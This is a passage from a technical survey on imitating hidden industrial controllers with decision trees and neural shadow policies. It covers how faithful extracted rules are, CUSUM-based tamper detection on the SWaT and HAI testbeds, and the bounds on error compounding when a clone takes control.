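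*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the staircase and the coarse steps by finding the diagonal splits itself and putting a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed command. It trains on the controller's outputs for states near those the controller normally visits, so engineers must be able to query the controller. The rules are also harder to read. User studies cited by Kohler and colleagues found ordinary trees easier to understand than trees with diagonal splits.

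Most extracted trees are still too big for a person to take in. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, began with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and removed the branches that the running policy used least, checking the reward after each cut. One tree for landing the spacecraft earned 90 per cent of the original network's reward with 1,024 leaves, only 52 per cent with 121, and 78 per cent with 32. They needed the reward check because some rarely used branches were crucial. Engineers with only a log could check agreement instead, but average agreement hardly changes when a rare branch disappears.

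#### ReShap's scores and its human study

Qian, Guo and Zhao trained trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions on all the states the original policies visited in two Atari games and the spacecraft task. For one spacecraft controller, the tree agreed with the original on 78.0 per cent of states and the logistic regression on 73.0 per cent, but the logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's reward. In each Atari game, one of the original policies took the same action at every step. A tree with a single leaf matches such a policy perfectly, but the match gives no information about how the policy would respond to different inputs.

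They also ran a study with 50 people. Participants received the feature values for four Ms. Pac-Man states and used a decision tree to work out the action. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, even if the original network would have acted differently. It therefore tests whether people can follow the tree, but not whether the tree helps them predict the network. A more useful test would ask people to predict the network's next action, some with the tree and some without. The printed trees also stop after three levels, but the agreement scores are for the full trees, so there is no score for the versions people read.

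### From agreement to explanation

A tree that agrees with the controller may not be the rule the controller uses. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has warned against relying on approximate copies as evidence of the rule a model follows. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) summarises her argument, they add another layer of opacity and potential error. The survey also describes an exact alternative for random forests, an algorithm that turns any forest into a single tree with the same output for every input. The algorithm has to read the forest's own trees, so it can't be applied to a controller whose internals are hidden.

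#### Same commands, different reasons

Two trees can fit a log equally well while using different conditions to choose the same action. In the two-tank plant, a tree that starts the pump when the upper tank falls below 150 centimetres fits the log as well as one that starts it when the lower tank rises above 650.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) produced the same situation with neural networks. They computed an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Then they trained 100 networks on that policy's action in every state, changing only the random starting weights. A model checker, which checks every state a policy can reach, showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically.

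On the original task, these 82 networks agreed exactly with the policy they had copied, but they did not all rely on their inputs in the same way. The fuel level mattered more than the taxi's horizontal position in some and less in others. The researchers then tested five of the networks on slightly longer versions of the task. With six jobs to do, their chances of finishing ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. With seven, two always failed, one always succeeded, and the other two finished 18 and 94 per cent of the time. The policy they had copied still succeeded every time.

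The power-grid tree may be another example. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input to measure how much each policy depended on it. The original network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on which equipment was connected where. An operator who used the tree to understand the network would therefore misunderstand what the network responds to. The measurement is less reliable when inputs vary together, as the researchers acknowledge, and in a power grid connections and loads are bound to do so.

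An engineered input such as pole urgency carries a similar risk. A tree that receives it will probably use it, even if the original controller computes nothing like it. The researchers' own guess about the rule then looks like a discovery.

#### Trees that change with the data

A different sample from the same controller can produce a different tree. If two tests are almost equally good at the top of the tree, chance decides between them, and everything below changes too. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, estimate the probability p that a fresh sample would lead to a different choice. If p is too high, they query the original model for more data. To bring the probability down from p to α, the sample has to grow from n to about

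n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Suppose 1,000 points leave a 20 per cent chance of a different split. Reducing it to 5 per cent takes about 3,800 points. If the chance is 40 per cent to begin with, it takes about 42,000.

Engineers with only a log can't collect more data, but they can refit the tree on random selections of whole runs. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) gives a simple score for such comparisons, which is how often corresponding nodes in ten extracted trees test the same variable at the same threshold. If the top test keeps changing, nobody should present it as the controller's reason. A stable tree can still be wrong. For example, if the fitting software always breaks ties in favour of the lower tank, all ten trees will test the lower tank.

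#### Where the disagreements fall

A tree may be wrong in the states that a safety reviewer cares about most. Tree-fitting algorithms choose the splits that most reduce the average error, so rare situations seldom get their own branch. Suppose a log has 100,000 rows, and in 50 of them the level sensor has failed and the controller keeps the pump off. If every leaf must contain at least 100 rows, no leaf can cover only the sensor failures. The finished tree could agree with the controller on 99.95 per cent of rows and still have no rule for a failed sensor.

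Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, also found that in ordinary prediction tasks, linear copies could match a neural network closely and still miss what made it more accurate than simpler models. Some copies predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

### Using the tree as a hypothesis

Even if a tree is not the controller's rule, it makes definite predictions about the controller that engineers can check. The tree that tests the upper tank predicts that the pump will still start at 150 centimetres after the plant loses water, while the tree that tests the lower tank predicts a later start. Engineers could decide between them using data from a single maintenance day when part of the system was drained.

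More generally, engineers can fit several trees that match the log equally well and look for inputs on which their predictions differ. They can then search the archive for such a case, or create one at the next planned shutdown if it is safe. Networks can also be compared this way, but comparing two trees shows which threshold or variable differs, which makes the test easier to design.

Even if no test is possible, a monitor can use the disagreement. Gross and colleagues combined their five taxi policies by allowing any action that at least one of them would choose. None of the five could finish ten jobs alone, but the allowed actions included a way to finish ten every time. A monitor could similarly accept any command that at least one well-fitting tree predicts. This should reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss tampering that matches one of the trees' predictions.

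A confirmed prediction supports the tree only under the conditions tested. If the pump starts at 150 after a leak, that is not evidence of what the controller does when a sensor fails.

### Which uses survive

Zhou and colleagues point out that a tree accurately describes how it makes its own predictions, even if chance partly determined its structure. This is enough for monitoring. When the tree raises an alarm, the operator can see that it predicted "on" because the level was below 30 per cent, and so knows what to check, whatever the controller's internal rule may be.

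It is also enough for a replacement, because the tree is then the rule that will run. A reviewer can inspect the tree before anyone installs it and notice what is missing. For example, an experienced engineer who finds no branch for a failed sensor will ask what the old controller did in that case, a question that a good agreement score would not have prompted. The tree is also easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues found a fault in a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong and fixed it by adding one node at the top.

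The network they had copied did not have that fault. A suspicious rule in a tree is therefore a reason to examine the original controller, but it is not evidence of a fault there. A tree with no suspicious rules doesn't show that the original is free of faults either, and a proof about the tree covers only the tree unless engineers can also bound the difference between the two.

The objection matters most when somebody uses the tree to explain a particular decision by the original controller, for example after an accident. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include information relevant to explaining its output. Average agreement is the wrong measure for this purpose. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested simple models, each fitted to explain one prediction of a more complex model. The simple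 models matched the complex model markedly less well close to that case than across the whole surrounding region. An investigator would need to know how well the tree agrees with the controller in states like the one before the accident, and the log may contain very few such states.

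## Detecting that a controller has changed

When a monitor compares a hidden controller's commands with a good shadow policy's predictions, the residuals should normally be small. A large residual may mean that the controller has changed, that the plant is in a situation the training log did not cover, or that the shadow policy has always been wrong in situations like this one.

Suppose the pump in the two-tank plant stays off when the shadow policy predicts "on". Three different causes could produce this same residual. Somebody may have lowered the starting threshold from 30 per cent to 20. The level sensor may have failed and be reading zero, in which case the controller is right to keep the pump off, but the shadow policy's training log contained no sensor failures. Or the shadow policy may have learned a threshold of 31 per cent instead of 30, which makes it briefly wrong in every cycle.

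### Why single-sample alarms fail

The simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever one residual exceeds a limit. Suppose a healthy controller's residual exceeds the limit in 1 of every 10,000 comparisons. The drones that Dash and colleagues studied update their commands 400 times a second, so a three-minute flight contains 72,000 comparisons and would produce about seven false alarms. To have one false alarm in a hundred flights, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 7 million comparisons. Engineers could reach that rate by raising the limit, but the monitor would then miss smaller changes.

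Isolated mismatches occur even when the monitor has the controller's own program. In *Forensic Investigation of Industrial Control Systems Using Deterministic Replay*, Walkup, Etigowni and colleagues connected a real industrial controller to a simulated chemical plant, recorded the traffic between them, and reran the controller's program on the recorded inputs. In ten minutes of normal operation, 60 of 40,060 log entries differed from the rerun by more than 1 per cent of the variable's range. Most of these mismatches occurred when an output changed quickly, such as when a valve went from closed to fully open, because the rerun was slightly out of step with the real controller.

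The researchers then replaced the controller's program with a malicious one that held every output at a fixed value. Several outputs now differed from the rerun for minutes at a time. A useful alarm therefore depends on how long a difference lasts as well as how large it is.

The ten-second rule that Chang and Khan used on the HAI testbed accounts for how long a disagreement lasts, but one agreeing sample restarts the count, so a command that was wrong for nine seconds in every ten would never set off the alarm. Adding up the residuals in fixed time windows is better, but an attacker can still split the disagreement across two windows so that neither total reaches the alarm threshold.

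### The cumulative-sum test

The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, avoids both problems by keeping a running total. At each step the monitor updates the total S:

S = max(0, S + |residual| − b)

Here b is an allowance for ordinary disagreement. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, then resets S to zero.

This example uses b = 1.5 and a threshold of 18, close to the values that Dash and colleagues used on several drones to decide when their learned model should take over. If the residual jumps to 6 and stays there, S grows from zero by 4.5 at each step. It reaches 18 on the fourth step, but the alarm comes only when S exceeds the threshold, on the fifth. At 400 steps a second, that is 12.5 milliseconds after the change. A constant residual of 2 adds only 0.5 per step and triggers the alarm on step 37. A constant residual of 1.4 is below the allowance b, so S stays at zero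 and the alarm never comes.

A single residual of 10 raises S to 8.5, and six samples of perfect agreement bring it back to zero. But a residual above 19.5 triggers the alarm by itself. If the controller often makes large jumps that the shadow policy predicts one sample early or late, engineers can cap how much any one sample adds to S.

The floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from delaying a later alarm. Without it, an hour of perfect agreement at one sample a second would lower S to −5,400. If the controller then changed and the residual jumped to 6, the alarm would come 20 minutes later instead of on the fifth sample.

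For an on/off command, each residual is either 0 or 1. With b = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the alarm goes off on the eleventh consecutive mismatch. A command that is wrong for nine seconds in every ten triggers it on the thirteenth second. The test misses a wrongly stopped pump if the shadow policy receives the pump's recorded status and starts predicting "off" after one sample, because S rises to 0.5 and then falls back to zero.

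#### Choosing the allowance and the threshold

The allowance must be larger than the average residual of a healthy controller, or S will climb until it triggers an alarm even when nothing is wrong. If healthy residuals follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average size is about 0.8σ, so b must be larger than that. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives a similar condition for monitors that combine several residuals into one number,

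z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where r is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix. With m residuals, the average of z is m, so b must exceed m. Making b much larger than necessary would hide real faults.

Once b is fixed, the threshold determines how often false alarms occur. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes how to calculate the threshold from a desired alarm rate, again assuming normally distributed residuals. A shadow policy's residuals are unlikely to fit this assumption, because they may be almost zero for hours and then large for a few samples around a switch. A safer method is to run the test on recordings of the healthy controller, set the threshold somewhat above the highest value S reaches, and check it on different recordings.

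An attacker who knows the allowance b can keep the residual just below it indefinitely. If the command is a valve position in per cent, an allowance of 1.5 lets an attacker hold the valve 1.4 per cent too far open for months. A more accurate imitation permits a smaller allowance, which limits the attacker to smaller deviations.

Engineers can also remove some false alarms before they reach the sum. Small measurement errors near a threshold often make a prediction wrong. Adepu, Brasser and colleagues address this in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* by running the control program on the whole range of plausible readings. If the tank level could be anywhere from 29.7 to 30.3 per cent, their method would accept both "on" and "off". Without this margin, 0.36 per cent of checks on a week of data from a water-treatment testbed gave false alarms, mostly because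 a valve or pump switched slightly early or late. With the margin and the usual setting for tank levels, there were no false alarms.

### Six controllers in a water-treatment plant

*Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (Chen, Poskitt and Sun, 2021) used this kind of comparison to look for changes in the programs of six industrial controllers (PLCs). The PLCs run SWaT, a scaled-down water purification plant that produces up to five gallons a minute, and each controls one stage of treatment. Together they have 36 sensors, 30 actuators and 1,747 input variables.

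The researchers had the controllers' code and translated all six programs into Python. They checked the translations against the running PLCs and could then try any input without touching the plant. To find which inputs mattered, they took values from a normal recording, changed one at random, and noted whether the program's commands changed. They kept every input that ever changed a command, which excluded timers and the variables that only raise alarms on the operators' screens.

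Next they gave the remaining inputs random values, ran the programs and recorded the resulting commands. The programs respond to levels such as "high" and "low" rather than exact sensor readings, so a small network first converts the readings into those levels. A second network, with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, then predicts the commands. It treats every combination of actuator states as a separate class, so a prediction is correct only if it gives the correct state for every valve and pump.

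The table gives the networks' accuracy on random inputs they had not trained on and the share of wrong predictions on the real plant.

| Controller | Accuracy, 10,000 examples | Accuracy, 90,000 examples | False-alarm rate on the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| PLC 2 | 0.9905 | 0.9930 | 0.239 |
| PLC 3 | 0.9667 | 1 | 0.004 |
| PLC 4 | 0.9660 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| PLC 5 | 0.9842 | 1 | 0 |
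| PLC 6 | 0.9888 | 1 | 0 |

For the real-plant test, the researchers recorded four hours of operation from several starting points, chosen to cover all the plant's normal states. They compared each predicted pump state with the actual one a second later. For valves, which take about eight seconds to open or close, they waited seven to ten seconds. Nobody was attacking the plant, so every mismatch was a false alarm.

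#### The error in PLC 2

The network for PLC 2 was right on 99.3 per cent of random inputs, but 23.9 per cent of its predictions for the real plant were wrong. Chen and colleagues traced all these errors to a single combination of inputs. An error on one combination hardly affects accuracy on random inputs, but the plant had that combination for much of the recording.

They added 100 copies of the combination to the training data, each with the correct command, and retrained the network. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.0001. The paper describes only one set of recordings from the real plant, so this figure probably comes from the same data that had exposed the error. It is good evidence that they fixed that error, but weak evidence that the network makes no similar errors in states that did not occur in those four hours.

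Some of the lower rates would also cause too many alarms without a test for persistence. At one comparison a second, a rate of 0.0009 gives 78 single-sample alarms a day, and 0.004 gives 346.

#### The 120 code changes

To test detection, the researchers made 20 altered versions of each PLC's program, each with one random change. They ran each version and the original on up to 5,000 random inputs and replaced any version whose commands never differed from the original's. For each of the final 120 versions, they collected 1,000 inputs on which its commands differed from the original's. The networks' predictions differed from the altered program's commands in all 120,000 cases, so the researchers counted all 120 changes as detected.

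The test used only inputs on which the change affected a command, which made detection easier. In those cases an accurate network will disagree with the altered program. A wrong prediction would also count as a detection, unless it happened to match the altered command. The experiment shows that the networks can detect a change when it affects a command, but it did not measure how long the plant would run before that happened. A change to the shutdown routine, for instance, might have no effect until the next shutdown.

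The researchers also considered an insider who knows the networks' parameters and can slightly alter the sensor readings. Larger alterations often changed a prediction. But to hide a code change, the insider must make the network predict the same wrong command that the altered program sends, and this seldom worked. An attacker who can change predictions at all could still cause repeated false alarms, which operators might start to ignore.

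Chen and colleagues had the code, so they could cover rare situations and look up the right answer when a prediction was wrong. They used networks instead of running the copied programs because a network hides the program from whoever operates the monitor, and because an attacker would have to evade the network as well as change the PLC.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

When an alarm sounds, engineers can compare the current situation with similar ones in the log. They can also train an *ensemble*, a group of models fitted to the same controller from different random starting weights or different selections of runs. The models should mostly agree in situations where the log is enough to determine what the controller does, but their predictions often differ in others.

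| Evidence | Controller changed | Situation is new | Shadow policy was always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar inputs in the log | Present, with a different command from today's | Absent | Present, with the same command as today's |
| Predictions of an ensemble | Usually agree | Often differ | May agree or differ |
| Start of the disagreements | At a particular time | When conditions changed | In the oldest recordings |

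Comparing the controller's current commands with the log gives the most direct evidence of a change, because it doesn't depend on the shadow policy being right. If the controller sent "on" in a hundred similar situations last year and sends "off" now, either its rule has changed or its output depends on something the log doesn't record.

A *novelty score* measures how unusual the present inputs are. One simple version is the distance to the nearest input in the training log,

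d(x) = min_i ‖x − x_i‖

after dividing each input by its normal variation so that centimetres and degrees are comparable. Engineers can calculate the same distance for healthy runs that they kept out of training, and treat an input as new if its distance exceeds nearly all of those.

The score has to be based on all the inputs together. In the two-tank plant, levels of 300 centimetres in the upper tank and 400 in the lower are each ordinary, but they add up to 700 instead of the usual 800 because the plant has lost an eighth of its water. Checking each tank separately would miss this, whereas the distance to the nearest pair of levels in the log is about 71 centimetres before any scaling.

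#### When a change creates a new situation

A high novelty score does not rule out a change in the controller, because a changed controller can put the plant in states it has not been in before. Suppose an intruder lowers the pump's starting threshold from 30 to 20 per cent. When the level falls to 25 per cent, the pump is still off. The log contains nothing like this, because the original controller would already have started the pump. A monitor that suppressed alarms in unfamiliar situations would therefore fail to warn the operator of the change.

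The first few mismatches are more informative. At 29.9 per cent, with the pump still off, the plant was in a state that appears in the log once per cycle, and the original controller always responded by turning the pump on. Engineers should check where a disagreement began before blaming it on a new situation. Labelling an alarm "unfamiliar inputs" is safer than suppressing it.

#### When every model makes the same mistake

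The PLC 2 error shows a weakness of ensembles. Chen and colleagues also trained a support vector machine and a random forest. Before the repair, the false-alarm rates for PLC 2 were 0.239 for the network, 0.2395 for the support vector machine and 0.2385 for the forest. Adding the one corrected combination reduced all three to 0.0002 or less, so the models had almost certainly made the same mistake. Their agreement could have misled an operator into concluding that PLC 2 had changed.

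Old recordings are a better check for this kind of error. If the shadow policy also disagrees with the controller in data from before the suspected change, the fault is probably in the shadow policy. Alarms that cluster around one switching threshold, as Chang and Khan's did, also suggest a missing input or a slightly wrong threshold in the shadow policy more than they suggest tampering.

Real changes are also rare compared with false alarms. Chang and Khan's 12 false alarms in 64 hours would come to about 1,600 a year. If somebody tampered with the controller once a year and the monitor always detected it, only about one alarm in 1,600 would be due to tampering. Many real changes would have innocent explanations, such as a software update or a new set point, so the maintenance record is worth checking early.

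### Monitors built without the code

Recent work has tried to detect changes without the controller's code. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *SRLR* that several state-owned operators classify their PLC code as confidential and are not allowed to share it, even with security contractors. Equipment vendors own some of the code, which even the operators can't read. But contractors can often record the controller's inputs and outputs.

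Their method searches for a formula that reproduces the controller's commands. A recurrent network proposes formulas one symbol at a time, and training rewards it when a formula fits the recordings. Integrals and derivatives would make some of these formulas very long, so the method can use the *Laplace transform*, which turns a derivative into multiplication by a variable s and an integral into division by s. A PID controller then becomes

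K_p + K_i/s + K_d s

For controllers with several modes, the method fits a formula to one stretch of data, removes the samples that the formula explains, and repeats this on the rest. This works only if each mode usually lasts for a while. The method also discards the worst-fitting samples as probable outliers and penalises complicated formulas.

One test used a simulated controller that keeps the frequency of a power grid stable and drops its integral term when the error exceeds 0.1. The method estimated this threshold at 0.0979. The researchers then simulated attacks that injected false commands, altered the controller's settings or briefly disabled it. They scored detection with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacked samples that set off an alarm, and has a maximum of 1. For altered settings, the formulas scored 0.996, compared with 0.974 and 0.929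 for two neural networks that predicted the same commands.

Two choices make these scores higher than a plant could expect. For every method, the researchers tried all possible alarm thresholds and reported results for the one with the highest F1, which an operator with no labelled attacks could not do. They also reported a second set of scores in which one alarm at any point in an attack counts as detecting the whole attack. Under that rule, all three methods scored 0.9999 on altered settings. The score of a model that did not predict the controller's commands at all rose from 0.77 to 0.996.

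On recordings from SWaT, the method produced 15 rules and scored 0.83, against 0.76 for the best alternative. Its alarms covered 72 per cent of the attacked samples, and its false-positive rate was 0.0068. Some false alarms came from readings that updated late, and others occurred while the plant was recovering from an attack. Part of the score came from simple limits rather than imitation. In 11 of the 36 attacks, the attacker altered a sensor reading that had no fixed relation to any actuator. Zhou and colleagues covered these with the limits, such as an alarm if one tank's level went outside 780 to 1,020.

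#### Programs recovered by a language model

Chang and Khan used a language model, Claude, to write a readable program that reproduces a controller's log. Claude works from a summary of the log and may check its program against the log itself up to three times. They tested this on 47 programs written by other people. The recovered programs matched the log exactly in 43 cases. On new random inputs of the same kind, they agreed with the original on an average of 94 per cent of steps.

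Agreement fell to 83 per cent on inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault or a counter reaching its limit. One program, a pulse generator, dropped from 100 to 13 per cent. Most of the errors were in parts of the programs that the original recording did not cover. For each of 31 imperfect cases, the researchers gave the language model one more recording of rare behaviour. Average agreement on other unseen inputs of that kind then rose from 80 to 98 per cent.

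This suggests that many disagreements a monitor finds in unusual conditions will come from gaps in the log. Engineers who can't run the original program on chosen inputs can still add recordings of rare events as they happen, once they have confirmed the controller was behaving properly.

The same approach detected the only attack on an actuator in the HAI recordings, in which somebody manipulated a pump command for 96 seconds. A fixed normal range for the command would have produced 489 false alarms in 64 hours, while the recovered program produced 12. But the attack's residual was the eighth largest among 3,839 one-minute windows, so several periods of normal operation looked more suspicious. One detected attack is also too few to estimate how many others the monitor would catch.

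### Faults that leave the residual at zero

If a fault was already present during training, the shadow policy learns it as normal behaviour. For example, if an engineer mistyped the pump's threshold as 20 per cent before the recording began, the shadow policy will predict a start at 20 per cent and raise an alarm if somebody corrects it. Walkup and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since it needs a clean copy of the controller's program. Regular retraining can make the problem worse, because a shadow policy retrained each month on the latest month of data will adopt any change that an attacker makes slowly enough.

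A change that has no effect on the commands also goes unnoticed, as when a program only steals data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and argue that an attacker who wants to cause physical damage must eventually change a command. That is true, but detecting the first wrong command may be too late to prevent the damage. Malicious code might wait for a certain date or an emergency, and until then the controller would match its shadow policy.

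Small changes in timing may also go undetected. Chen and colleagues' networks received no timers as inputs, and the comparison on the real plant allowed valves up to ten seconds to respond, so a program that sent a valve command two seconds late might well have passed.

False sensor readings are harder to detect, because even a perfect copy responds to them just as the controller does. Walkup and colleagues demonstrated this by using a compromised operator screen to repeatedly set a reactor's target pressure to zero. The controller opened a valve, which wasted raw material. The rerun program responded the same way, so the comparison looked almost identical to one from normal operation. Their software could still help an investigator who was already suspicious, because it traced the valve's movement back to three log entries, one of which contained the false target.

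Dash and colleagues' drone monitor can detect false sensor readings because its learned model is a deliberately imperfect copy of the controller. The researchers left out some inputs that fluctuate strongly during an attack, so the model responds less to the false readings than the real controller does.

Another solution is to check the readings against the physics of the plant. Adepu and colleagues combined the programs of all six SWaT controllers with a simple model of the water:

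next level = level + c × (inflow − outflow)

where c converts a flow rate into a change in level. If an attacker makes the level sensor report a steady value while water flows in, the reading conflicts with the flow meters. Their system detected all 36 attacks in the SWaT recordings, including those on sensors. It needs at least one honest controller that is physically connected to the compromised ones, and it can't tell which controller is lying. An attacker can also move the plant slowly within the error margins, although the researchers expect the controllers' own safety limits to prevent serious harm.

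Adepu and colleagues had the control programs. For hidden controllers, shadow policies could replace those programs. The plant model would check the readings, and the shadow policies would check the commands. A false reading would then show up as a conflict with the plant model, even if the shadow policies' residuals all stayed at zero.

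## Letting the shadow policy take over

A shadow policy that predicts commands almost perfectly can still run the plant badly. Its mistakes do no harm until it takes over. After that, each mistake can move the plant into a state absent from the training log, where the policy is more likely to make another.

### How fast errors can build up

Suppose the commands are discrete and the shadow policy disagrees with the controller on a fraction e = 0.0001 of steps. In a run of T = 100 steps with the controller in charge, we expect eT = 0.01 disagreements. The disagreement rate stays at e no matter how long the run lasts.

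To see what can happen after a takeover, let each step cost between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). Until its first mistake, the shadow policy sends the commands the controller would have sent, so the plant passes through the same states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e_t, the model's error rate at that step of the recorded runs. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1. The extra cost is then at most

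Σ_t e_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ_t e_t = eT²

where e is the average of the e_t. With these numbers, eT² is 1, a hundred times the 0.01 expected while the controller was in charge. The cost reaches this limit if all the errors fall on the first step, because 1 per cent of runs then go wrong immediately and lose all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the limit is about half as large.

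Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with T². One is predicting each item in a sequence from the item before it. If the items are zeros and ones and the model receives its own last prediction instead of the correct item, one mistake makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels it. At the same e and T, the model makes about 0.5 mistakes on average instead of 0.01. A shadow policy that uses the last command as an input has a similar problem, because after the takeover that command is its own.

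The bound becomes useless once T exceeds 1/e, or 10,000 steps, because the extra cost can never be more than T. A plant that needs one command a second reaches 10,000 steps in just under three hours, and a drone that needs 400 a second reaches them in 25 seconds. Many plants do much better than the worst case. If the shadow policy starts the pump at 28 per cent instead of 30, the tank gets a little emptier than usual and then refills normally.

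#### The bound for DAgger

DAgger collects the controller's commands in states the learner reaches, and its bound on the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. The proof by Ross and colleagues compares runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the controller for the rest. Each additional learner step replaces one of the controller's commands with the learner's, which is wrong with probability e. A wrong command adds at most u to the total cost if the controller acts from then on. Going from no learner steps to T takes T such replacements, so the extra cost is at most euT.

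| Method | Where e is measured | Bound for T = 100 | Bound for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | States the controller reaches | 1 | 100 |
| DAgger, u = 1 | States the learner reaches | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| DAgger, u = 5 | States the learner reaches | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The DAgger bound requires the controller to answer queries about the learner's states. The controller must also be able to recover from a mistake, because otherwise u can be as large as T and the advantage over cloning disappears. The model has to fit the controller's answers in all the states collected during training. These cover a wider range than the original log, so e may be higher than for cloning. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, which is about a hundred when u = 1 and T = 100. Even then, the full bound includes an added constant that could easily be the largest term when eT is only 0.01, although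 more rounds would shrink it.

#### Counting runs instead of steps

Engineers can seldom query a hidden controller, so it matters whether cloning always performs as badly as its reputation suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) obtained a better bound by using the probability p that a whole run contains at least one disagreement. The two policies behave identically until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever one is in control. A run with no disagreement has no extra cost, and any other run has an extra cost of at most T, so the average extra cost is at most pT.

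This agrees with the older bound, since p can be as large as eT. The new result applies to a deterministic controller and a model trained with cross-entropy loss. Its bound on p depends on the number of recorded runs and the range of rules the model can represent, but not on the length of a run, so doubling T doubles the bound on the cost instead of quadrupling it. The model must be able to represent the controller's rule exactly and must use the same parameters at every step. A decision tree that receives the tank levels and the pump's status meets both conditions for the pump rule. A network that lacks one of the controller's inputs may be unable to represent the rule exactly.

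Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the possible rules, no method that queries the expert can improve on this dependence on T. DAgger can still help if each step has its own model. They caution that their result may not apply when the model cannot represent the expert exactly.

An engineer can estimate p from a log. By the earlier calculation, if 459 independent runs contain no disagreement, p is below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, so for 100-step runs the average extra cost is at most 1. This bound applies only to takeovers that begin and continue under the same conditions as the recorded runs. Most takeovers happen because something has gone wrong, so the conditions will often be different.

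### When commands vary continuously

Consider a plant with one state variable x, which changes at each step according to

x′ = 1.2x + u

Without control, any deviation x from zero grows by 20 per cent per step. The hidden controller applies u = −0.7x, which gives x′ = 0.5x, so deviations halve at every step. If the shadow policy has instead learned u = −0.15x, then x′ = 1.05x and deviations grow by 5 per cent per step.

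The difference may be barely visible in the log. If the controller keeps x near 0.01, its command is about −0.007 and the prediction is about −0.0015, a gap of 0.0055. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the range of an actuator that runs from −1 to 1. But if the shadow policy takes over at x = 0.01, the deviation reaches about 0.11 after 50 steps and 1.3 after 100.

The size of the prediction error does not show whether the imitation is dangerous. A model that had learned u = −1.25x would be wrong by the same 0.0055, but it would give x′ = −0.05x and settle the plant faster than the original controller. Any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 keeps this plant stable. Noise that is in the archive but did not reach the controller lowers the estimated gain towards the lower limit. If this noise has 3.7 times the variance of the true readings, a least-squares fit estimates a gain of 0.7 as 0.15.

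The bounds based on e don't help here, because disagreement is hard to define. If only an exact match counts as agreement, the model disagrees with the controller on every row, so e is 1 and eT² is useless. If any error below 0.01 counts as agreement, e is 0 on this log, and the bound would wrongly imply that the model performs no worse than the controller.

#### Results for continuous commands

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this difficulty is general. A model can learn a smooth function from n samples with an error of about 1/n and still almost never output the exact value. The guarantees that rely on exact matches, including the one by Foster and colleagues, therefore don't apply to deterministic controllers with continuous commands.

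They also prove that errors can grow exponentially even if the plant is stable on its own and the expert is smooth and stabilising. For some families of such problems, any method that learns only from the expert's runs and produces a smooth, deterministic policy can have an error that grows in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a limit. At T = 100, 1.05^T is about 130.

The proof uses two plants whose controllers produce identical logs. Each controller stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other. A smooth imitation that matches the log must destabilise one of the plants, and the engineer can't tell from the log which plant they have. An engineer who knew the plant's dynamics could reject the policies that make it unstable, which is a good reason to build a plant model before any takeover, even though a shadow policy that only monitors doesn't need one.

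If the plant may be unstable without control, the error can grow as 2^T for every method that learns only from the expert's runs. This theorem holds only when there are enough state variables (at least about 43 for T = 100), so it doesn't cover the one-variable example, where the gain could be computed exactly from a clean log.

In a simulation of one of the difficult stable plants, the cloned policy controlled the plant worse as training continued, although its error on held-out data kept falling. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the plant recovered from them by itself. The researchers designed these as worst cases. Foster and colleagues cloned a controller for a simulated walking robot, which also takes continuous commands, and found that the clone's loss of reward did not grow with the length of the run.

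#### Remedies that need no queries

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two practical remedies. The first is *action chunking*, in which the model predicts several commands at once and sends them all before it uses a new reading. This works if the plant is stable by itself, because small errors then fade while the chunk runs, and the model can't amplify them by reacting badly.

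The upper tank in the two-tank plant is stable in this sense. A fuller tank drains faster, so water levels that start apart move closer together under the same pump commands. Chunking would be dangerous in the plant x′ = 1.2x + u, because a disturbance that arrives just after the model chooses five commands grows by a factor of 2.5 before the model can respond.

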